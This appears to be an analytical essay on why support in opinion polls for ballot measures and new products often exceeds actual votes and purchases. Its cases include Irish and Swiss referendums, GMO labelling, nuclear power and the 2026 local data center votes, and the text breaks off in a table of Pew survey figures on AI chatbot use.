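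Most of the drop in support came in the last month. For measures with three polls, Jarvis estimated that support fell by 10 to 15 points in nearly every age, race, party and education group in the three and a half weeks between the second and third polls. For measures with only two polls, it fell by about 5 points over two months.

That difference helps to separate the effect of campaigns from the effect of growing caution. If people simply became warier as voting day approached, support should have fallen by similar amounts for both sets of measures. Jarvis suggests that the measures with more polls were more fiercely contested, which would explain their larger fall in support. But Jarvis admits that the number of polls is a crude measure of how hard anyone campaigned.

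The 11-point average is probably too high for ballot measures in general. The Field Poll worked for media clients and skipped 60 of the 149 measures on the ballot in those years, many of them because they weren't very interesting. The 89 it polled probably had livelier opposition.

There were exceptions even among those. Proposition 57, which let the state borrow to finance its debts, rose from 33% to 50% support in the polls and passed with 63% of the vote in 2004. California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage trailed by 44% to 49% in the last poll but passed with 52%. Same-sex marriage is one of the subjects on which Hopkins found that polls tend to err in a predictable direction.

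Early polls in Ireland have also been a poor guide to results. *Forecasting Referendums* (Quinlan, Lewis-Beck and Qvortrup, 2025) used polls from one to two months before 21 Irish referendums to forecast the yes vote. The forecasts were wrong by 13 to 14 points on average. This figure counts both overestimates and underestimates, so it isn't comparable with Fisher and Renwick's 3.3 points.

The three researchers did at least as well without using polls. Their model predicts the yes vote from things like economic growth, the main governing party's last election result and whether any party outside the government backs the proposal. It was off by about 9 points on the 42 referendums they used to build it. When they predicted each referendum since 1992 using only earlier ones, it was off by 11 points.

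The model was built after the votes it covers and has a separate term for the Good Friday Agreement, the 1998 peace settlement for Northern Ireland, so it may do worse on future votes. In the model, proposals to change the rules of elections and government got about 19 points less support than others, all else being equal, which fits the idea that people are more cautious about some kinds of change.

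### Surveys on the general idea

Surveys about a policy in general can be further from the result than any campaign poll. The most systematic evidence comes from Jonathan Robinson of the data firm Catalist and the political scientists John Sides and Christopher Warshaw. They matched about 200 state ballot measures since 1958 with estimates of what people in each state thought about the issue. The estimates come from Warshaw's model, which also produced the figures for background checks on gun buyers. The model uses national polls to estimate how opinion varies with characteristics like race and education, then applies those patterns to each state's population.

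In an interview with Grossmann (2022), *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*, Robinson put the correlation between survey estimates and votes at 0.6 to 0.7. States and issues with more support in surveys therefore tended to have more support in the vote, but surveys explain less than half of the variation in results.

The most popular proposals, from both the left and the right, fell furthest short of their survey support. Robinson's examples from the left were gun control and the minimum wage, although the minimum wage measures still passed. The examples from the right were parental consent for abortion and education changes such as charter schools. Surveys came closest to the vote on issues that divided the public evenly.

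Part of this pattern would appear even if nobody drew back from anything. When two measurements are imperfectly related, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The pupils with the best marks in one exam usually do a little worse in the next, because some of them were lucky the first time. For surveys and votes, the best straight-line prediction is

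expected vote = average vote + b × (survey support − average survey support)

where b is the correlation multiplied by the spread of the votes and divided by the spread of the surveys.

Suppose that surveys and votes both average 60% support and are equally spread out, and that the correlation between them is 0.65. A policy with 86% support in surveys should then get about 77% of the vote, which is 9 points less, and a policy with 40% should get 47%, which is 7 points more. Morris describes this kind of pattern in the study's charts, where surveys overstate support for popular policies and understate it for unpopular ones. If voters were simply cautious about change, the vote for unpopular changes should be lower than in surveys too.

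However, regression to the mean can't explain the gun votes. Support for Nevada's measure was estimated at 86%, as in the example, but the measure won 50.4% rather than 77%. Random errors would also have pushed some of the four states up and others down, but all four fell short. Nearly two-thirds of the average shortfall had already appeared in the first polls on the measures themselves, though some of the missing support had gone to "undecided". We would expect this if people are answering different questions in surveys and on ballots.

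California's Proposition 21, a 2000 measure on juvenile crime, shows that even two official descriptions can produce a gap that large. Jarvis reports that the first Field Poll used a short version of the text and found 30% support. A few weeks later, it turned out that most voters would see a different version, which got 55% support.

The choice of measures also matters, because campaigners favour ideas that look popular. Robinson found that about 90% of the measures had majority support in the estimates. Suppose campaigners poll ten ideas, each with true support of 52%. By chance, some will poll at 48% and others at 56%. If campaigners go ahead only with the ideas that polled at 56%, those ideas will seem to lose 4 points by the vote.

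Luck of this kind matters less for Warshaw's estimates, which pool many surveys. But ballot measures could be unrepresentative in other ways. Legislators can pass a popular policy themselves if nobody powerful objects, so the popular policies that reach the ballot may be the ones with determined opponents. A large lead in the polls could also encourage campaigners to write a more demanding law than most supporters had in mind, as may have happened with California's $18 minimum wage.

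*Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* (Robinson, Warshaw and Sides, 2023) reports experiments that test for status quo bias directly. In 2020, about 3,000 people answered questions about government-run healthcare and paid family leave. Some respondents were asked whether they supported a government-run healthcare system, and others whether they supported changing from the current system to a government-run one. Two other versions offered a choice between the reform and an alternative, one with a reminder of the current system and one without.

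In 2022 they asked about 6,000 people about expanding Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), parental consent for abortion, background checks and legalising marijuana. One group got standard survey wording, another was told that the policy would change the law, and a third read language from a ballot measure. Robinson told Grossmann that mentioning the change reduced support, mostly among people who were unsure or weakly in favour. In some cases the ballot language had as large an effect.

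The researchers concluded that status quo bias probably explains some but not all of the difference between surveys and votes, and that the effect didn't always go in the direction they had predicted. Their results also count slightly against the view that people draw back when a choice is real. Participants in the experiments weren't deciding anything, so any fall in support came from the wording. If a pollster can produce the same fall by mentioning the current law, part of what looks like caution in the voting booth comes from differences between the survey and ballot questions.

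### Ireland in March 2024

On 8 March 2024 Ireland voted on two changes to its constitution. The family proposal would have extended the definition of the family to "durable relationships" outside marriage, and the care proposal would have replaced a passage about women's duties in the home with one about care within families. An Irish Times poll published a month earlier put support at 53% for the family proposal and 60% for the care proposal, according to Gript. Both lost by more than two to one, and the care proposal had the highest no vote of any Irish referendum, McMorrow reported.

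Ireland's electoral commission, An Coimisiún Toghcháin, had pollsters interview people up to the eve of the vote and as they left the polling stations. The figures below come from its *Care and Family Pre-Referendum Data Report 2024* (2024) and *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024). They exclude people who were undecided or didn't give a vote.

| | Yes to family proposal | Yes to care proposal |
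|---|---|---|
| 23–29 February | 61% | 59% |
| 1–4 March | 61% | 60% |
| 5–7 March | 49% | 42% |
| Leaving the polling station | 42% | 33% |
| Official result | 32% | 26% |

The largest drop appeared in polls taken a few days before the vote. That timing fits the campaign explanation better than the idea that people changed their minds in the voting booth. The 5–7 March figures come from only 371 interviews and could easily be off by 5 points, but a fall of 12 to 18 points is too large to be sampling error.

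The exit poll overstated the yes vote by 7 to 10 points. Caution, campaigning and question wording can't explain this gap, because the respondents had already voted. An Coimisiún Toghcháin ruled out sampling error and mistakes by individual interviewers, and concluded that people who voted no had probably been more likely to refuse an interview.

If people who voted no also avoided the earlier polls, those polls overstated support by several points from the start. In that case, changes of mind don't explain the whole difference between the last polls and the result, which was about 16 points for each proposal. The same doubt applies to the smaller gaps in Fisher and Renwick's data, since few countries run a survey that could reveal the problem.

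Many voters decided late. In a poll taken after the vote, 43% said they had decided on the family proposal on the day or in the three days before it, and 46% said the same about the care proposal. People planning to vote no on the family proposal often complained that nobody had defined a "durable relationship". One woman told interviewers that the yes side wasn't convincing her and the no side was raising questions. She added, "if I haven't made a decision by 8th March, I will vote No".

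Two Swiss campaigns in 2026 were exceptions. The population cap lost hardly any support, and the fireworks ban kept its majority.

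## When voters decided on technologies

Past votes suggest that people are readier to keep a technology out than to remove one they already use. In 1990, Swiss voters stopped the construction of new nuclear reactors for ten years but refused on the same day to phase out the ones already running. In 40 of 41 local votes in November 2026, American voters opposed data centers, which house the computers behind AI and other online services.

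Many of these limits change the law to keep something else the same, such as a town or the food supply. Votes on them therefore help show whether voters protect the existing law or the way things are around them.

### Labels on modified food

California voted on labels for genetically modified food in 2012, and Washington state did so in 2013. Both proposals had large leads two months before the vote but narrowly lost.

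In September 2012, a poll for the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found 61% in favour of California's Proposition 37 and 25% against. By late October, 44% were in favour and 42% against. In Washington, the Elway Poll found that support fell from 66% in September 2013 to 46% in October, while opposition doubled from 21% to 42%. The table leaves out undecided respondents. It also includes a 2016 Swiss initiative to close nuclear reactors once they were 45 years old, which gfs.bern polled twice.

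| | Early poll | Late poll | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| California food labels, 2012 | 71% | 51% | 48.6% |
| Washington food labels, 2013 | 76% | 52% | 48.9% |
| Swiss reactor closures, 2016 | 61% | 51% | 45.8% |

Most of the fall came between the two polls, when support dropped by 10 to 24 points. It dropped by only 3 to 5 points between the late poll and the vote, which is close to the average gap in Fisher and Renwick's final polls. Little of the fall therefore remains to be explained by people losing their nerve in the voting booth.

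Food and seed companies, including Monsanto and PepsiCo, spent about $46 million against the California measure, while supporters spent about $9 million. In Washington, opponents spent about $22 million and supporters about $8 million. The companies argued that labels would add hundreds of dollars a year to a family's grocery bill and encourage lawsuits. They also mocked the exemptions, which covered restaurant meals and meat from animals raised on modified feed.

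Spending on this scale probably affected the vote, but the arguments were also well chosen, because people tend not to think of a label as costing money until someone tells them what it would cost.

General surveys had overstated support even more. In January 2013, a New York Times poll found that 93% of Americans wanted labels on modified food, 27 points more than in the first Washington poll and 44 points more than in the vote. Support for background checks had also fallen from general surveys to polls on the measure, and again in the vote. In Oregon in 2014, a third labelling measure lost by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million.

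Many Americans did want labels. Nearly half of the voters in three states backed them after hearing the case against, and Vermont's legislature required them in 2014 without a referendum. But anyone who took the 93% as a forecast would have been wrong about all three votes.

### Nuclear power and modified crops

California's nuclear initiative of June 1976 won only 32.5% of the vote, much less than food labeling did. It would have banned new reactors and gradually reduced the power of existing ones unless the industry accepted full liability for accidents and the legislature was satisfied about safety and waste. Voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November.

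This may not be an example of the gap. In a national Harris poll in 1975, 63% of Americans favoured building more nuclear power plants and 19% opposed it, so the initiative proposed restricting something most people supported.

Californians also had a milder option. Days before the vote, Governor Jerry Brown signed laws that blocked new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste, but left existing reactors alone. Some people who wanted tighter control could therefore vote no and still get much of what they wanted.

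Swiss voters have decided on nuclear power many times, and twice they voted on a mild and a strong restriction on the same day. The table includes their votes on genetically modified crops and on a later energy law.

| Swiss vote | Restriction | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | Build no new reactors for ten years | 54.5% |
| September 1990 | Phase out nuclear power | 47.1% |
| May 2003 | Renew the moratorium and limit how long old reactors run | 41.6% |
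| May 2003 | Close all reactors | 33.7% |
| November 2005 | Grow no modified crops for five years | 55.7% |
| November 2016 | Close reactors after 45 years | 45.8% |
| May 2017 | Energy law that bans new reactors | 58.2% |

The pairs from 1990 and 2003 are the best evidence here, because the voters, the date and the public mood were the same for both proposals in each pair. Both times, the moratorium got 7 or 8 percentage points more than closure, so some people who voted against closing reactors must have been willing to stop building them.

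Status quo bias may not be the only explanation for this, because closing a reactor also costs more than not building one. If the 2016 initiative had passed, three of Switzerland's five reactors would have had to close the next year. Opponents warned that the country would import electricity from coal plants abroad and that the reactors' owners would demand compensation. Even a voter with no attachment to the status quo could have found those good reasons to vote no.

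The 2017 law won 12 points more of the vote six months later. It banned new reactors but let existing ones run as long as they were safe. The government and parliament also supported it, which usually helps in Switzerland, and it included subsidies for renewable energy, so the ban on new reactors can't explain the whole 12-point difference.

The moratorium on modified crops required almost no sacrifice. Swiss farmers were not growing such crops commercially, the farmers' union supported the initiative, and shoppers had nothing to give up. The initiative won in every canton even though the government and parliament opposed it, and parliament has extended the moratorium several times since. In 1998, two-thirds of voters had rejected a much broader initiative, whose ban on genetically modified animals would have affected medical research already under way.

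Voters can reject even a moratorium, as they did in 2003. They had approved the first one in 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster. By 2003 it had run out and nobody was about to build a reactor, so voters had less to fear from new ones. The new proposal also added conditions for old reactors, which gave voters more to lose from the restriction.

Voters have also shut down technology that was already in use. In 1989, 53.4% of voters in Sacramento, California, voted against keeping the Rancho Seco nuclear plant open. The plant, owned by the local public utility, had broken down repeatedly, and customers' bills had risen. People can reject a technology they are familiar with if they have found it unreliable and expensive.

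### The nuclear freeze

In 1982, ten American states voted on a nuclear freeze, a proposed agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. The freeze won in nine states, with support ranging from 52% in California to 76% in Wisconsin, and lost in Arizona.

A nuclear freeze is an unusually clear case of a large policy change meant to keep things as they are, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have had to give up a weapon it already had. National surveys were also a fairly good guide to how the votes turned out. In a New York Times/CBS News poll in May 1982, 72% favoured a freeze, although most people opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger.

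But the freeze votes were advisory and had no legal effect, so a voter who liked the idea but worried about the details could safely vote yes. By the definition used for the gap, these votes were closer to very large surveys than to binding decisions.

### Electronic identity

In most of these votes, the proposed legal change was to restrict a technology, but in the two Swiss votes on electronic identity, it was to introduce one. An electronic identity is an official digital proof of who someone is, used online or on a phone. Each time, parliament had passed a law to introduce it, and opponents collected signatures to force a referendum.

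In March 2021, 64.4% of Swiss voters rejected a law that would have let private companies issue an electronic identity under state supervision. In a 2019 survey commissioned by critics of the plan, 87% of respondents wanted the state to issue it, so polls could pick up the opposition early if they asked who should issue the identity.

The government then proposed a law under which the state would issue the electronic identity itself, which removed the main objection of 2021. It passed in September 2025 with 50.4% of the vote, a rise in support of almost 15 points in four and a half years. That rise would be expected if people were judging a particular law rather than the idea of electronic identity, though voters may also have become more used to digital services.

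The second vote was still far closer than expected. A gfs.bern poll in September put support at 59%, almost 9 points above the result. Swiss government proposals usually gain support during a campaign, but this one lost support very late. Opponents had warned about surveillance and about pressure to use an identity that was supposed to be voluntary. Late caution about an unfamiliar technology would explain the drop well, but a poll that reached too few opponents would produce the same gap.

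### The data center votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures about data centers, and all but one of the votes went against the centers. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 of the measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes Fortune's slightly higher count of 45 measures, with the same single exception.

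Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, according to Greenwood (2026) in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. These included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Others set zoning rules or required a local vote on projects above a certain size. Bans passed in every Ohio community that voted on one (The Blade, *Ohio voters reject large data centers in all 10 communities with bans*, 2026).

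Some of the 41 were advisory, including two in Illinois that expressed opposition to data centers. But most of the bans were binding, and at least one had immediate consequences. Voters in Trenton, Ohio, limited new data centers to 25 megawatts of electricity, far below what the largest ones use. *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026) reports that this blocked a plan for the city to annex 600 acres for an Amazon project.

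Most of the results with available vote shares are lopsided. The table includes an earlier vote in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where residents wanted a say over large tax-funded development districts. Cities also use these districts to support data centers.

| Place | The vote against data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trenton, Ohio | Yes to a 25-megawatt limit | 80% |
| Wilmington, Ohio | No to rezoning four parcels of land | about 80% |
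| Port Washington, Wisconsin (April) | Yes to public votes on large tax districts | 66% |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Yes to extra reviews of large projects | 24% |

The Trenton result comes from Knobel (2026), *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*, and the Wilmington result from The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. The vote on the Port Washington measure was 2,710 to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) called that measure the first of its kind.

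### What the Ohio poll got right

Ohio is the best place to compare these votes with a survey. In April 2026, researchers at Bowling Green State University had YouGov ask 1,000 registered Ohio voters whether they favoured a temporary ban on building data centers, to allow time to find out more about their effects. Alexander, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Survey of 1000 Ohio Registered Voters, April 2026 Toplines*, report that 71% were in favour, 17% were against and 12% were not sure. (Trapnell dates the 71% to October, but it matches the April survey.)

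The question's wording should have inflated support, because it proposed a temporary ban, gave a sensible-sounding reason and mentioned no cost. Also, only 26% of respondents had heard or read a lot about data centers, and 16% had heard nothing. Based on the results for food labels or background checks, a reader might have expected support to be 20 points lower in votes on actual bans.

Trenton's voters supported a permanent limit about as strongly as people surveyed supported a ban. In the survey, 71% favoured a ban, or 81% if those who were unsure are left out. In the vote, 80% backed the limit, 9 points more than the survey's raw figure. Wilmington's result was about the same.

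The close match is partly luck, because the survey covered the whole state while the votes took place in towns where people already had a reason to be angry. The restrictions' wins in all 21 Ohio contests are also weak evidence of the size of the gap between polls and votes, since a restriction with 71% support in a poll could lose 15 points and still pass.

A statewide vote would have been a much better test. The campaign group Conserve Ohio wanted to put a constitutional ban on large data centers on the November ballot. It needed about 413,000 valid signatures and had recorded 76,626 when it gave up on 2026, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026). It now hopes for a vote in 2027. Collecting that many signatures takes a large organisation, so the shortfall isn't good evidence of weak support. But without a vote, nobody knows how the 71% would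 have held up across Ohio.

Opposition to data centers also grew during the year, whereas popular proposals usually lose support. Ohio Northern University's *October 2025 Northern Poll shows that Ohio voters support solar farms* (2025) reported that Ohioans had "mixed views" on AI and data centers. By September 2026, 78% of likely voters supported a temporary ban, according to Bowling Green State University's *BGSU Poll* (2026). The share who thought data centers were bad for home energy costs rose from 60% in April to 69% in September. Some of the change may come from the switch from registered to likely voters.

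Robert Alexander, who directs the polling, thinks most Ohio politicians changed their public positions because of surveys like these. If so, voters heard fewer and fewer objections to restrictions from people they trusted. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and won his Senate race. Whalen (2026) points out in *Voters across the country reject data centers* that both Republican and Democratic towns restricted data centers. The votes on background checks, by contrast, had closely followed party lines.

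### Which status quo did voters protect?

If voters simply preferred the existing law, a restriction should do badly when it requires a yes vote and well when it requires a no vote. The data center votes can be used to test this because they included both kinds.

Trenton and Wilmington, both in southwest Ohio, voted on data centers on the same day. Opponents had to vote yes in Trenton but no in Wilmington, and in both towns about 80% voted against data centers. With only two towns, the similar results could be a coincidence.

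Overall, voters passed 27 of the 28 measures in which yes meant restriction, rejecting only Harwood's. They also rejected all of the other 13, which were presumably in favour of data centers. In one of these, Boulder City, Nevada, asked voters to allow data centers in a nearby valley. Ballotpedia News (2026) reported in August that voters had decided four measures by then and had gone against data centers each time, whether that took a yes or a no.

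So a preference for existing law explains almost nothing here. People voted for new laws as readily as they voted down permission to build. (In Wilmington it isn't even obvious what the existing law was. The city had approved the rezoning, for a $6 billion data center, before residents petitioned for a vote on it.)

A preference for keeping the town as it was fits much better. In nearly every case, the side that promised less construction won. But people may just dislike data centers and vote against them in any circumstances. Votes on closing data centers that were already running would help distinguish the two explanations, but there were hardly any. The closest case is Trenton, where 80% voted for a new limit even though, Nissley reports, it leaves the future of a half-built data center in doubt.

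The Swiss nuclear votes are more informative on this point, because the same people voted on new and existing reactors. They suggest that a preference for the status quo shifts the vote by about 7 or 8 points, if none of the difference comes from the higher cost of closure. That would decide a close vote, but it is much too small to account for 80%, so most of the opposition in Trenton and Wilmington must have come from what people thought of data centers.

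The food label votes are inconclusive because it is unclear which status quo the labels threatened. The labels would have changed what shoppers saw on familiar products, but they could also have kept producers from adding modified ingredients without telling shoppers. The same-day pairs and the comparison of yes and no votes deserve more weight.

### Harwood

Harwood, near Fargo in North Dakota, was the exception. Greenwood reports that 325 people voted against its measure and 105 in favour. The measure was one of the mildest. It would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city could approve large industrial projects.

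Harwood's result is the opposite of what we would expect if voters feared large changes more than small ones, because towns elsewhere passed complete bans. Local circumstances help explain it. Applied Digital had already announced a 280-megawatt data center in Harwood in August 2025, and the city council had approved it the next month. The measure would not have affected that project, so residents who were angry about it had little to gain from voting yes unless someone proposed another one.

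Harwood also had an opposition campaign. The mayor said the reviews would be a financial burden for a small city and could put off other businesses. The regional chamber of commerce opposed the measure and helped a group of residents pay for leaflets against it, according to the Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Supporters complained that the summary on the ballot made the measure sound more burdensome than it was. One supporter, Michael Swartz, said he "probably would have never voted 'yes'" himself if he had known only the summary.

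This resembles the campaigns against food labels, where opponents attacked the cost and details of a measure without having to defend what it targeted. Voters who object to data centers may also find a measure that adds paperwork less attractive than a ban. But opposition from local leaders isn't enough to defeat a restriction. Wilmington's leaders wanted the land rezoned for a data center, and about four in five voters rejected the rezoning.

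The Harwood vote is weak evidence. Only 430 people voted, the measure also covered other kinds of industry, and campaigning, wording and caution could each explain the result. The mayor objected to people treating the vote as a referendum on data centers.

### Who got to vote, and what they objected to

Many of the 41 votes followed a specific proposal that had upset people nearby, so the towns that voted weren't typical American towns. In Janesville, Wisconsin, the proposal was an $8 billion campus of 11 buildings on the site of a former General Motors factory, according to Ballotpedia News (2026). Any project on the site that costs more than $450 million now needs voters' approval.

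Places with weaker opposition are less likely to appear in the count. Ballotpedia lists a measure in Joplin, Missouri, that failed to reach the ballot after opponents of a data center collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. A town where everybody welcomed a data center would have had no reason to vote on one. Conserve Ohio also helped many Ohio communities write their measures, so the 21 results there are not independent tests.

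Most of the objections that reporters heard were about local effects. Whalen lists energy costs, pollution, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that an organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida before the election said people kept bringing up data centers and their utility bills. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, so it doesn't show how many were thinking about AI itself.

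Bowling Green's April survey shows how much location matters. Respondents were asked for their view of building data centers at three distances:

| Where | Favourable | Unfavourable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their own community | 24% | 62% | 14% |
| Elsewhere in Ohio | 37% | 47% | 16% |
| In the United States overall | 42% | 42% | 16% |

Opposition was 20 points lower for the country as a whole than for people's own community. By September it had risen to 55% for the country and 75% locally, still a 20-point difference. In April, 71% of respondents wanted a temporary ban and 47% had an unfavourable view of building elsewhere in Ohio, so at least 24% wanted the ban without holding that view.

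People also saw little to lose from banning data centers. Only 34% of respondents thought data centers were mostly good for local jobs, and 30% thought they were mostly good for local tax revenue. A town that bans them can still use services that run in data centers elsewhere. By contrast, Californians voting on food labels had been told to expect higher grocery bills, and Swiss voters who wanted to close the reactors had to think about where their electricity would come from.

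More votes were due in December, including one on 15 December in Mandan, also in North Dakota, on whether to ban data centers that use 25 megawatts or more (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). A developer has proposed such a data center there, but construction has not begun, so Mandan's voters have a more direct choice than Harwood's did.

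## What people say they will buy and use

Voters usually decide after a campaign, on wording that pollsters may not have used. Shoppers who tell a researcher they will buy a new television face no campaign against it, and the television in the shop is much like the one the researcher asked about. Many of them still don't buy it, so campaigns and ballot wording can't be the only reasons people fail to do what they said they would.

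People also often buy things they hadn't planned to buy and use technology they expect to do harm.

### From intention to action

Across many kinds of behaviour, the correlation between what people intend and what they do averages 0.53, so intentions account for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. This doesn't show that intentions cause much of that behaviour, because someone who has run every week for years will intend to run and then do it mostly out of habit.

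Experiments that strengthen the intentions of one group and compare its later behaviour with that of a control group are a better test. Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 such experiments in a 2006 meta-analysis. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group scored higher than 75% of the control group on intention, but higher than only 64% on behaviour. (With no effect, both figures would be 50%.) A later review, *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, concludes from this meta-analysis and from statistical simulations that changing people's intentions doesn't guarantee that their behaviour will change.

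These experiments are about changes, so they can't show whether surveys overstate or understate the total number of people who will act. That depends on how many people plan to act but don't, and how many act without having planned to. *Consumers’ Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) gives the example of people who fully intend to buy a car but then lose their job or see interest rates rise. Other people have no plans to buy one until their old car breaks down.

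Any one person without a plan is unlikely to buy, but there are so many of them that in many studies they made most of the purchases, according to Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*. If a share i of people intend to buy, a share f of them follow through and a share n of everyone else buys anyway, then

share who buy = i × f + (1 − i) × n

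Suppose 10 people in 100 tell a survey that they plan to buy a car, but only 4 of them do. If 9 of the other 90 also buy one, the survey understates sales, because 10% planned to buy a car and 13% bought one, even though most of the people who planned to buy didn't.

The same mismatch between what people say and what they do would reduce support for a popular policy. If 80% of people support it and 15% on each side end up doing the opposite of what they said, support falls to 71%, because supporters outnumber opponents four to one. At the same rate of switching, 22% of people would buy a product that only 10% said they wanted. This is regression to the mean again, and it would happen even if nobody became more cautious.

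### When intentions predict sales

Purchase intentions can still help forecast sales. Armstrong and colleagues used them to forecast car sales in France and the United States and subscriptions to American wireless phone services. Each of the four methods they tried for turning intentions into a forecast beat a simple projection of past sales in all four datasets. Averaging the four methods gave errors about a third lower than the projection's. However, an earlier study of cars and houses had found that past sales were a better guide than intentions.

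The researchers had deliberately chosen products for which they expected intentions to predict purchases well. Their conditions are that the purchase should be important to the buyer, who should have a plan and be able to carry it out. The person answering should be the one who decides, and should answer accurately. New information should also be unlikely to change the plan before the purchase.

A referendum on an unfamiliar proposal doesn't meet that last condition, because campaigners spend weeks giving voters new information. Many people who answer an issue poll don't have a plan either, because nobody has told them there will be anything to decide.

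Companies can still use a survey that is wrong by a consistent amount. If 12% of people said last year that they would buy a car and 9% did, a forecaster can subtract 3 points from this year's figure. A new product has no earlier sales to compare with survey answers, so forecasters use a correction from similar products, and the forecast's accuracy depends on how similar those products really are. Anyone using an issue poll to forecast the first vote on a policy has the same problem.

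Different questions would help a little in predicting what people will do. An 11-point scale asking people their chance of buying seems to predict purchases better than other scales. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, also conclude that researchers learn more from probabilities than from a yes or no. Pollsters could ask people how likely they are to vote for a measure, which would at least separate firm supporters from those who are just being agreeable.

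### Plasma televisions and blogs

In the late 1980s the company GO developed a computer that people could write on with a pen. GO raised $75 million and attracted plenty of enthusiasm, but the computer was, in the words of its founder's account, "a great product that doesn't sell", and the company closed after about six years.

In *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using*, the marketing researcher Alexander (2008; not the Ohio pollster) tested whether this is a general problem with very new products. In August and September 2004, 2,692 people said which of 28 entertainment and communication technologies they owned and which others they intended to get in the next six months. Four months later, 620 of them reported what they had bought.

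Follow-through was low for all products and lowest for the newest. Alexander's model gives rates of 28% to 37% for plasma televisions and 13% to 19% for blogging services. Both rates would probably have been somewhat higher after the full six months.

Alexander measured newness by asking the people who wanted each product whether it would let them do something new, whether they would have to change their habits, how unsure they were of the benefits, and how unsure they were that the benefits would be worth the cost. Total scores on these four questions could run from 4 to 20. Plasma televisions scored 8.9 and blogging 11.8, so even the newest product in the study wasn't very new to the people who wanted it.

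Newness also made people less likely to say they would buy in the first place. They were more than four times as likely to plan to get the least new products as the newest ones. Demand was weaker when people were uncertain about a product and when they expected to have to change their habits. Whether the product let them do something new made no clear difference on its own. Xiao and colleagues suggested something similar after repeating the status quo experiments.

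This is some of the better evidence that people draw back from uncertain change. They were already somewhat cautious in their survey answers, and they became more cautious when they had to act. Opposition campaigns don't explain the pattern, because nobody campaigned against blogs between the survey and the decision. Price doesn't explain it either, because the effect of newness got stronger when Alexander controlled for price and existing ownership.

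There are two reasons to be cautious about this finding. First, in a stricter analysis that treated each product as a single case, the link between newness and follow-through was statistically significant only with those adjustments. Second, fear may not be why people didn't buy. Those who intended to buy the newer products were less likely to have worked out when and where they would do it, and they didn't come across as much new information about them, so some probably just never got round to it.

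Low follow-through among shoppers is likely to exaggerate how many supporters a proposal would lose in a referendum. Shoppers can put off a purchase indefinitely, and each month of delay counts as a failure to follow through. Because a referendum has a set date, supporters who turn up have to choose then, although some may not turn up.

### Price, effort and defaults

When people say what they will buy, they seem to give little weight to price. In Alexander's stricter analysis, after accounting for newness and existing ownership, people were no less likely to plan to get the more expensive products. This may be partly because some expensive products, such as plasma televisions, were also very attractive. But the result fits the hypothetical bias in what people say they would pay.

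Even a tiny amount of extra effort can matter in real choices. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) built an experiment into the launch of a digital wallet, an app for holding digital money, among thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students chose between wallets that differed in how well they protected privacy from companies, the government and the public. The researchers listed the featured wallets in random order, and the order affected which wallet students adopted. Many ended up with one that didn't match the privacy preferences they had stated.

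Small incentives also led students to give up private data, including data about their friends. Reassuring information that was irrelevant to the risk had the same effect. Telling students more about what they were giving up didn't make them more likely to act on their stated preferences.

Website designers can steer people in much the same way. *Designing Consent*, a field experiment from January 2026, varied the banners that ask people to accept cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. With a neutral design, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. When the researchers put an option behind extra clicks, many people switched to one that was easier to reach. Many others closed the banner without choosing, so the default applied.

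*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) finds, in another online experiment, that uncertainty about the risk drives people's apparently inconsistent choices about privacy. It argues against reading such results as evidence that people only say they care about privacy. The finding is compatible with the failure of extra information in the wallet experiment, because a notice can explain what an app collects without telling people how likely they are to be harmed by it.

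The result about friends' data suggests another problem with inferring approval from behaviour. The student got the incentive by giving up their friends' privacy. Someone who takes that deal could still sensibly vote for a law against it, since the law would also stop their friends from doing the same to them. A law can also change the default, so that people get the protection they say they want without having to look for it.

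So the surveys predicted students' choice of wallet poorly, but that choice would also be a poor way to predict their votes on a privacy law.

### Using AI while expecting harm

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and many more Americans expect AI to harm society than to help it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. In the survey, 49% said they use chatbots, including 24% who use them every day. The overall figure was 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the question in between. Asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, 40% expected it to be negative and 16% positive. Most of the rest thought it would be equally good and bad.

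It is tempting to conclude that people use a technology they think is harmful, but those totals don't prove it. Since 49% and 40% add up to less than 100%, the users and the pessimists could in principle be different people. With more common worries, some overlap is unavoidable:

| View | Share of adults | Smallest possible share who hold it and use chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make their personal information less secure | 71% | 20% |
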